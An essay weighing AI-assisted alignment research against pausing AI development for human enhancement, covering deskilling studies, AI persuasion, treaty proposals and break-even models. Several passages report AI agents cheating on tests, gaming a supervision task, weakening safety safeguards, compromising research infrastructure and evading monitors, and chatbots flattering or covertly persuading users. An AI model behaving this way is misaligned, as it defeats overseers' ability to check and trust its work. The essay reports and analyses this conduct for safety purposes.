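The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in an assistant meant to help researchers notice their mistakes.

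*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of two kinds of judgement that alignment researchers need. In one task, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Since nobody knows the right answers in philosophy with certainty, a score on that task depends partly on whose judgement sets the standard.

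Anthropic published a more direct test on alignment research in April 2026. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. For example, the weak teacher might get 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model might get 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. A teaching method that brings the strong model to 75 per cent would then close three-quarters of the gap.

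Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap. The AI copies closed 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method closed 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics questions and 47 per cent on coding, but made no significant difference when the team tried it on one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer.

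AI can therefore already beat people at a piece of alignment research if someone has reduced it to a number the AI can check repeatedly. People on Anthropic's team chose the number, caught the cheating and found that the method did not carry over. Those tasks are much closer to judging whether a superintelligence is safe than the task they gave the AI.

Alignment research may also grow because more people do it. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, people moving from other teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The count measures where researchers directed their effort, so it doesn't show whether each of them got more done.

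As AI takes over the coding, researchers spend a larger share of their time on judgement. Suppose a researcher spends 70 per cent of their time on code and experiments and 30 per cent on deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the code and experiments five times faster, judgement takes up 68 per cent of the researcher's time. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research.

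### Fast progress in mathematics

AI has made its most dramatic progress in mathematics, where results can be checked unusually reliably. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used its internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

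These systems do more than search for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In October OpenAI released AI results on 372 open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, had developed a technique that connects two distant areas of geometry and analysis. He was stunned to find it in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative".

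This weakens the case for waiting for cleverer humans if what alignment lacks is ideas. It also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI able to solve problems the best researchers can't would be clever enough to be dangerous. AI systems have now solved many mathematical problems of that kind, and people are still in charge of them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that solving alignment requires understanding minds, motives and deception, and that this makes an AI far more dangerous than skill at number theory does.

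People can use so much AI mathematics largely because it can be checked exactly. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results, and that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs or partial results and repaired 14. Such mistakes take up some of mathematicians' time but do no lasting harm.

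Suppose the model had offered a wrong solution to each of the other problems. An exact checker would reject them all, but reviewers who accepted half of them would be in much the same position as the author in the earlier example, with fewer than one in five of their accepted solutions being right. Producing more ideas is useful when an exact checker can test them, even if most are bad, but otherwise it mainly gives reviewers more chances to accept a wrong one.

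A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement expresses what they meant. This usually takes careful reading by an expert when the theorem is about prime numbers, but for alignment somebody would first have to turn "this system will not harm people" into mathematics, and nobody knows how. Even if AI could prove many theorems about an idealised safe agent, researchers would still have to judge whether a real system resembled it.

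AI mathematics could still help with parts of alignment research. Some alignment proposals rest on a mathematical claim, for example that a given training method can't reward a certain kind of lie, and AI could settle such claims in hours. Researchers could also look for more ways to turn alignment questions into ones with checkable answers. But capabilities research already has more of these questions, so it will probably gain more from the same tools.

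AI can also produce results faster than people can understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because he has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers if and when they understood them. Mathematicians who can't follow a proof can at least rely on a checker to verify it, but alignment researchers have no such checker for arguments that a system is safe.

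### Whether researchers lose their skills

People who rely on AI may become worse at judging its work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested one version of this worry at Anthropic and published the results in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI.

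The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when checking AI-written code. Scores also seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Those who let it write everything mostly scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain ideas typically scored 65 per cent or more. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may just have been more eager to learn.

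Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had found something similar among nearly 1,000 pupils in a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on maths practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where nobody could use AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

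Both trials tested beginners soon after they had used the AI, to see whether they had learned a new skill. A researcher with fifteen years' experience in alignment is more likely to lose an old skill through lack of practice. The best-known evidence on this is a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The clinics had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had each carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

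The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were now missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

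The patients in the two periods may have differed, since the study compared one period with another instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, which is lower than their earlier rate without it. This suggests that something besides skill had changed. The study was also too short to show whether the loss would last. People usually recover a rusty skill faster than they first learned it, so a few weeks of working without AI might have restored the doctors' skill.

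No one seems to have run a comparable study on alignment researchers, though it would not be hard. A team could plant known errors in AI-written experiments, ask its members to find them without help, and record how many they found each month. If the number fell, they could work without AI for a month and see whether the number recovered. This would show whether the loss was lasting or temporary, which none of the three studies could show.

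### Judgement with an AI adviser

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast events such as exchange rates, giving some an AI assistant based on GPT-4 and others a much weaker model. The forecasts made with GPT-4 were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. The researchers told one GPT-4 assistant to reason like an expert forecaster and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates, but the two helped about equally. Much of the gain may therefore have come from having more information, or from thinking about each question for longer, and less from the quality of the assistant's reasoning.

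AI advice can also mislead people who know it may be wrong. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI in medicine. Half could consult correct AI advice, and the other half could consult AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73 per cent.

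Doctors can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but people who never find out could easily overestimate how much AI has helped them, as METR's programmers did. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues found the same mistake in an experiment where 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance.

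Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may also make people surer of themselves. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more. An alignment researcher who wants an AI to criticise a favourite theory can reduce the flattery somewhat by not saying whose theory it is and asking the AI to argue against it.

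Shared advice could be a bigger problem than bad advice. When Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave writers story ideas from an AI, readers found the stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike. In the earlier example, ten reviewers caught nearly every wrong proposal because their mistakes were independent. If all ten first consult the same model, they may all accept the same wrong proposal. Alignment research may already suffer from shared assumptions, and most people who work on it now get advice from a few models made by a few companies.

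This suggests having each of the ten reviewers write down a judgement before seeing the AI's. The team could compare the two sets of judgements later. That would keep the mistakes fairly independent and show whether the AI was changing people's minds for good reasons.

### Opinions and values

AI help can influence what people believe as well as how well they reason. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In later experiments with over 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect on topics such as the death penalty. Telling people that the assistant was biased did not get rid of the effect.

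Those experiments lasted only a few minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla followed people for eight weeks in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. By the end, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single, openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

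The result is reassuring about hidden influence on side topics. A researcher who uses AI for code and occasionally mentions politics will probably not change their political views because of it. The result is much less reassuring about alignment, which alignment researchers discuss with AI openly and at length, sometimes for hours a day. That makes their situation closer to the conversation that moved people by 21 points, although an assistant that answers questions is usually not trying to persuade anyone.

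The total shift depends heavily on how long the effects last. If the covert chatbot kept moving people by 1 point every eight weeks, without fading, it would move them by about 32 points in five years. But in a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of a chatbot's effect on political opinions remained after a month. If 40 per cent of any shift survived each month, new persuasion would soon only offset the fading, and the total would level off at about 1.2 points. No one has followed users long enough to say which estimate is closer.

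Some changes in belief after talking with an AI do last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had over 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still that much lower two months later. The AI mostly gave accurate facts, so the participants had good reason to change their minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so people can't treat being persuaded as a sign that the AI was right.

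All these experiments measured opinions about policies or facts, which people can change without value drift. No study seems to have measured how people weigh, say, present lives against future ones before and after a year or more of working with AI.

AI assistance has a clear advantage over the drugs and implants that altered people's motives, because it influences people mostly through words, which they can save and reread. If Anna's values had changed while she worked with an AI, her colleagues could search her conversations for the arguments that had changed her mind. She had agreed in advance to accept long arguments with people who were free to disagree, and an AI could be a good partner for these. But she might not have agreed to an AI that its maker had trained to favour certain conclusions, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have a financial interest in what alignment researchers think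 of AI.

Even a small shift could matter if every researcher shared it. Ordinary differences between colleagues would hide a 1-point change in one researcher, but they would not cancel out a 1-point change that the same model caused in everyone in the same direction. Nobody inside the field would be in a good position to notice the shared change.

### How often AI assistants cheat

Researchers must also be able to trust an AI assistant's report of what it did. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. For example, an agent might cheat by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The last column of the table assumes that a model cheats at the same rate in every task and that the tasks are independent.

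| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99% |

A safety company has good reason to choose scenarios in which cheating is tempting, so the rates in everyday work may well be lower. The differences between models are more informative than the exact figures. The least honest model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the most honest, so a researcher can avoid a lot of cheating by choosing a more honest model. But Astra, the most honest of the five, was well behind Fable in Epoch's test of real work, so researchers may have to choose between honesty and competence.

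Even a low rate of cheating is a problem when agents do a lot of work. At Gray Swan's rate, a team that gave Astra 1,000 tasks could expect about eight cases of cheating, and would have to find them among the honest results. Someone usually discovers a false result in programming when the program fails, but in alignment, an agent that made a safety test look more reassuring than it was might leave no sign of it.

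EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an incident report the company published in October. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

Researchers can use one AI to monitor another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed an agent's actions and had to flag any agent secretly working on a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on its capability relative to the agent's. A weak model that people trust may therefore miss what a stronger agent is doing, while a monitor as capable as the agent may be just as hard to trust.

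## Forecasts and the case for delaying superintelligence

AI tools already speed up capabilities research, while no treatment yet makes anyone a much better researcher. If that continues, superintelligence could exist before the first strongly enhanced child finishes school. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so their plan depends on stopping AI development first.

### Halting AI before enhancing people

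In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a plan in which governments shut down the development of more powerful AI everywhere, and many enhanced researchers then work on alignment for years or decades. They say that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even if medical AI helped make some people much cleverer than Einstein, they doubt that those people could design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race.

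They also invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue later about whether governments should ban or subsidise enhancement. This makes political sense because a halt needs broad support and enhancement is controversial. But a halt only gives people more time. Carlsmith calls a global pause a "waystation", after which people would still have to reach either a safe superintelligence or a lasting decision not to build one. One advocate of embryo editing warned in early 2025 that it would be unfortunate to win a pause and have no plan for using it.

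### MIRI's draft agreement

The supplement also contains *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer only as an illustration because they are not experts in international law. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

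The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. That is strict, since about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵, ten times the limit, by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level.

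Countries would also ban research that makes AI much more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. They could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the offending project. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it could not build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions could end once alignment researchers had years of proven success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a single monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. None of these conditions requires enhanced researchers.

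Scher and colleagues admit that no government now has the will to sign such an agreement. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, suggests starting with a smaller agreement that would be easy to check. The United States and China might agree to stop companies from openly releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities. But he doubts that the world has 10 or 20 years to build up slowly from there.

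Progress in AI may already have made parts of the draft too weak. Scher and colleagues wanted development to stop before anyone trained an AI that could do much of AI research itself, because once such an AI existed, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI agents now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed today would probably need some controls on use too.

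### When enhanced researchers could start work

Benson-Tilsen thinks $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make strong embryo methods technically possible within 5 to 10 years. If that money arrived now, the first births would come in about 2032–2037, and children who began research at 22 to 25 would start in about 2054–2062. These dates don't account for slow uptake or regulatory obstacles, both of which Benson-Tilsen expects. Money has also been hard to find. In early 2025, an advocate complained that a scientist with a promising way of turning stem cells into embryos could not raise $4 million for tests on primates.

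A more cautious programme would take longer. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's work expects doctors to wait until a first, lightly modified generation has grown up healthy before attempting larger changes. The commenter guesses this would take about 50 years in all, but says they haven't looked into it.

Some advocates turned to enhancing adults because adults would not need to grow up first. Benson-Tilsen says brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory arrive much sooner than embryo methods. But if progress continues at its past rate, implants with a million connections are more than 45 years away. Nobody seems to have published a careful forecast for gene editing that would greatly raise an adult's intelligence.

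Emulation looks even further off. In a 2025 survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist expected an emulated roundworm in about 2045, a mouse in 2065 and a human in 2125. Few of the respondents work on emulation, and AI could greatly speed up the work, so the human date is little more than a guess.

AI developers expect to reach their own goals much sooner. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

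| Development | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Before 2028 (65% likely) | Legg's estimate |
| Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | OpenAI's goal |
| Researchers born from strongly enhanced embryos | 2054–2062 | Benson-Tilsen's 5–10 years, plus time to grow up |
| The same, after a trial generation | Mid-2070s | A commenter's guess |
| Adults with a million-connection implant | 2070s | Past rate of progress |
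| Emulated human | About 2125 | Median of surveyed neuroscientists |

The first enhanced researchers would arrive 26 to 34 years after OpenAI's target. Legg and OpenAI are both part of the industry and may be too optimistic, but AI would still come first even if their forecasts were two decades too early.

Some time might remain between minimal AGI and superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, developers will make three to five years' progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much faster acceleration at 10 to 20 per cent. The cautious commenter expects superintelligence 1 to 10 years after AGI, and a child would not have time to grow up under either guess.

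People who doubt that AGI is close have more reason to start enhancement without waiting for a pause. In early 2025 Benson-Tilsen thought it very overconfident to believe that humanity knew enough to build AGI this decade, and he has since said there is a substantial chance that there will be time for embryo methods. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have weakened the case for longer timelines, because they include ideas that experts had missed for decades. The best remaining argument for longer timelines is that AI still falls short of professional standards in much ordinary research.

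If superintelligence has a 4 per cent chance of arriving each year from 2028, there is a 35 per cent chance that it will not exist by 2054, when the first enhanced researchers could start. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, that chance falls to 6 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably fund enhancement at the 4 per cent rate even if no government ever agreed to a pause, but at 10 per cent, enhancement without a pause would almost certainly come too late.

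### A break-even calculation

A long pause is useful only if it holds, or if a broken pause still leaves the world better off. Suppose that a pause has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year. It then lasts 30 years with a probability of 0.97³⁰, or 0.40. Suppose also that humanity goes on to build a safe superintelligence with probability 0.8 after a pause that holds, but only 0.3 after one that breaks, perhaps because a secretive and careless project gets there first. The overall chance of success with delay is

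0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.50.

Delay is therefore better only if the chance of success without it is below 0.50. All these inputs are made up, and the result changes a lot with the length and stability of the pause.

| Length of pause | 1% chance of failure a year | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 30 years | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 50 years | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

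Thirty years is only about long enough for the first enhanced children to begin research. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have years or decades after that, so the bottom row may be closer to their plan.

The top row is too generous, because the oldest enhanced children would be only about four when a ten-year pause ended. If ordinary researchers used those ten years to raise the chance of success to 0.6 instead of 0.8, delay would give an overall chance of 0.52 at a 3 per cent failure rate. That is slightly better than the 30-year pause, so waiting for enhanced researchers makes sense only if they would greatly improve the odds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several forecasters, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a similar proposal in July 2026 to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

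Enhancement may also account for little of the benefit of a long pause. The 0.8 chance of success could come from a 60 per cent chance that enhancement works, with success at 0.9 if it does and 0.65 if ordinary researchers do the work over the 30 years instead. A pause without any enhancement programme would then give 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.44. Enhancement would add only 6 percentage points, partly because the pause usually fails before the enhanced researchers are ready.

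People disagree most about the chance of success without delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to zero, so for them even an unreliable pause is worth trying. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of success without delay at 0.90 would also expect a broken pause to do less harm. If the chance of success is 0.98 after a pause that holds and 0.85 after one that breaks, the overall chance with delay is 0.90, the same as without it.

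The calculation also treats a pause that fails in its second year the same as one that fails in its twenty-ninth, although the later failure would leave much more finished research. It omits nuclear war and other disasters that could happen during the pause, people who would die waiting for better medicine, and the possibility that the pause becomes permanent. It also assumes that governments can start a pause. If that is unlikely, people who want to reduce the risk may do more good by preparing for a world without a pause.

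### Automated alignment researchers

The main rival plan is to use AI to do the alignment research. Carlsmith argues that an AI as good at this work as the best humans should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, since a superintelligence could do the same work and much more. So if people can align a superintelligence unaided, they can also align an automated researcher. They could then run many fast copies of it. The plan might also succeed where unaided people would fail, because they would only have to solve the easier problem of aligning the researcher themselves.

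Carlsmith also describes how it could fail. The AI might secretly sabotage the research, or people might be unable to tell good work from bad. A company might have too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or might spend too little time and computing power on the work. He would automate experimental work first, because people can check it fairly well. They could then run a huge number of experiments on ways to supervise conceptual work, such as dividing a difficult judgement into smaller ones. He thinks people have "a real shot" at doing this safely, though he finds failure worryingly plausible.

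*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more detailed version, in which 10,000 AI researchers, as trustworthy and competent as the best people, each work at ten times human speed. Together they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. They could build a slightly more capable successor, check it, and let it build the next one, so they would not need to align a vastly superior mind straight away.

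The first AI in the chain might only need to follow instructions on research projects that take a person a year, rather than have good values in every situation. Its first project could be to build an AI that does the same on two-year projects. The essay suggests that the one-year AI could supervise its successor by using many copies of itself to grade each piece of work, or by testing it on historical questions whose answers only the supervisor knows.

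Small errors could add up over a chain of AI successors. If each of ten successors has a 95 per cent chance of being as trustworthy as the AI that built it, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Approving each successor would therefore require very good evidence, and one mistaken approval could mislead every later supervisor.

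Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment either, and an honest one would say so. They think the job needs an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, which nobody should build or trust before solving alignment. Developers also have no supply of correct solutions to train an AI on and couldn't check whether its proposal was safe. A commenter on the essay added that the plan assumes what it needs to prove, because a trustworthy first AI is already a large part of the solution. The essay's defender answered that this AI need not be much smarter than people or do work they can't evaluate.

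Scher and colleagues are less absolute. They think automated alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but that relying on it is irresponsible when failure could be fatal.

Current AI systems provide evidence for both sides, because they have solved very hard problems without taking over but have sometimes cheated. The two sides disagree mainly about work that nobody can score.

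Yudkowsky and Soares's objection about checking also applies to enhanced humans, since ordinary officials might not understand an enhanced team's design. Carlsmith points out that people judge research partly by the researcher. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but much less that an AI is. Enhanced humans would keep this advantage as long as their values did not drift. But Carlsmith also says that anyone who expects the best automated researchers to fail must explain why enhanced humans would succeed. Greater intelligence is one possible answer, but only if enhancement takes people well beyond the best researchers alive.

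The rival plan, in which AI does the alignment research, also needs some delay. Carlsmith thinks a frantic burst of automated alignment research would be extremely dangerous while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he also thinks it unwise to count on a sustained global pause or on emulation. The practical choice may therefore be between pausing for months or years while AI does the work and pausing for decades while people do it.

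### Using limited AI to speed up enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI built for biotechnology might speed up enhancement. Carlsmith likewise considers a narrow "scientist AI" that would help people achieve brain emulation. Such an AI might be safer than one that does alignment research, because its work would require less reasoning about human psychology, computer security or how AI systems escape control. But the training data of today's leading models already covers these subjects, so a developer would have to train a new model on carefully chosen data to get the full safety benefit.

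The draft agreement could allow this, because it permits specialised AI for medicine and scientific discovery. If AI made the laboratory work five times faster, embryo methods would be ready in one or two years instead of five to ten. The first births would then come in about 2028–2029. But AI can't shorten childhood, so the first researchers would arrive in about 2050–2054, only four to eight years earlier than without the speedup.

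AI would make a bigger difference to adult enhancement and emulation, where research causes most of the delay. But a faster emulation project would also produce partial emulations sooner, so a pause would have to control brain research as well as AI. Gene editing in adults is less dangerous in this way because knowing which genes to change would help little in building a mind in software.

### A long pause for philosophy

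Dai wants a pause of several decades, ideally with human enhancement, even if researchers solve the technical part of alignment sooner. People might use obedient AIs to remake the world according to badly mistaken values, or the AIs might unintentionally persuade people to adopt such values. Dai thinks preventing this may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone right. Dai expects this to take decades at least, judging by fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

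Other problems might take as long to solve. People can't know how to treat AI systems well without a better understanding of consciousness, and advanced AI may concentrate power in ways that no known institution can prevent. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people will gain powerful tools before they get reliable advice on how to use them.

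*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* describes an alternative in which people build human-level AI and pause before superintelligence. During the pause, the AI could help with philosophy and make everyone richer. But the plan doesn't reduce the risk that the human-level AI is itself misaligned or that criminals misuse it. It also requires people to stop just before AI starts improving itself, when stopping might be hardest.

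Someone objected to Dai that politicians and company owners, not the best philosophers, would make the important decisions, and that an AI could be wiser than those decision-makers long before it was wise enough to satisfy Dai. Dai replied that AIs might give very different answers to different people, and that leaders might not ask the right questions or trust the answers. If governments refuse to pause, Dai would use AI for high-level strategy as well as philosophy, and would first ask it which questions to ask.

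Dai's argument gives a reason to delay that does not depend on alignment being almost impossible. It also makes it harder to say when the delay should end. A treaty could require several years of successful alignment tests, but philosophers have no agreed test for having solved metaphilosophy.

### Cheaper computing and secret projects

The longer a pause lasts, the less computing power a violator needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²² in a little over six. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and nobody could reasonably inspect them all.

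This is why limits on chips are not enough and why the draft agreement would restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also explains why limits on chips fall short. The restriction on research would have to work very well, because even if it slowed the annual improvement from 3-fold to 1.2-fold, developers would need about 240 times less computing after 30 years. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold.

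Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during such a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended, leaving society no chance to get used to weaker systems. The draft agreement would reduce this danger by also restricting research on faster chips, though this would burden more of the economy.

Secret projects could also undermine a delay. Inspectors would have some advantages in finding them, because Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use spies.

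Most countries have kept to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since it came into force in 1970, but India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons or tested a nuclear device for the first time since then. That is four cases in 56 years, or about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the 30-year pause in the break-even calculation would succeed with probability 0.36 instead of 0.50. A ban on superintelligence might not survive even one such case, although the nuclear treaty survived all four. On the other hand, countries that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have less reason to cheat than countries that wanted a bomb.

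Bourgon puts some of his hope in social pressure. He says tens of thousands of people could edit the genes of a human embryo to make a baby, but hardly anyone does, because scientists decided it was wrong and shun those who try. This example of restraint is awkward for supporters of enhancement, because an embryo-editing programme would have to break the same taboo.

### Enforcement and personal freedom

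To keep a pause going, governments would need the power to track chips, inspect data centres and watch researchers, perhaps for half a century. Bostrom fears that these powers could push the world towards totalitarian rule. A government could also classify its critics' work as banned research, or use inspections to spy on rivals.

Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse such powers, but think that racing ahead is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the process transparent. The United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research without having become a police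 state.

This reply is fairly convincing for large data centres, which ordinary people don't own. It would weaken as dangerous AI needed less computing power and inspectors had to look at smaller machines. A pause that was tolerable in its fifth year could be oppressive by its thirtieth, around the time the first enhanced researchers were starting work.

### The cost of waiting

During a delay, people would also keep dying of diseases that a friendly superintelligence might cure. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or about 1.9 billion over 30 years. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it.

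In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same sum would allow a risk of at most 33 per cent.

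Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research continues. In his models, the best choice is usually a delay of less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. In many of them, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. He assumes that progress slows after that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to bring a new burst of progress decades later, which his models don't include.

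His models also count only people alive today. Giving equal weight to the many generations that could follow makes extinction a far greater loss and can justify a much longer wait. Interests also differ among people alive today, since an 80-year-old with cancer has good reason to want superintelligence soon, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one.

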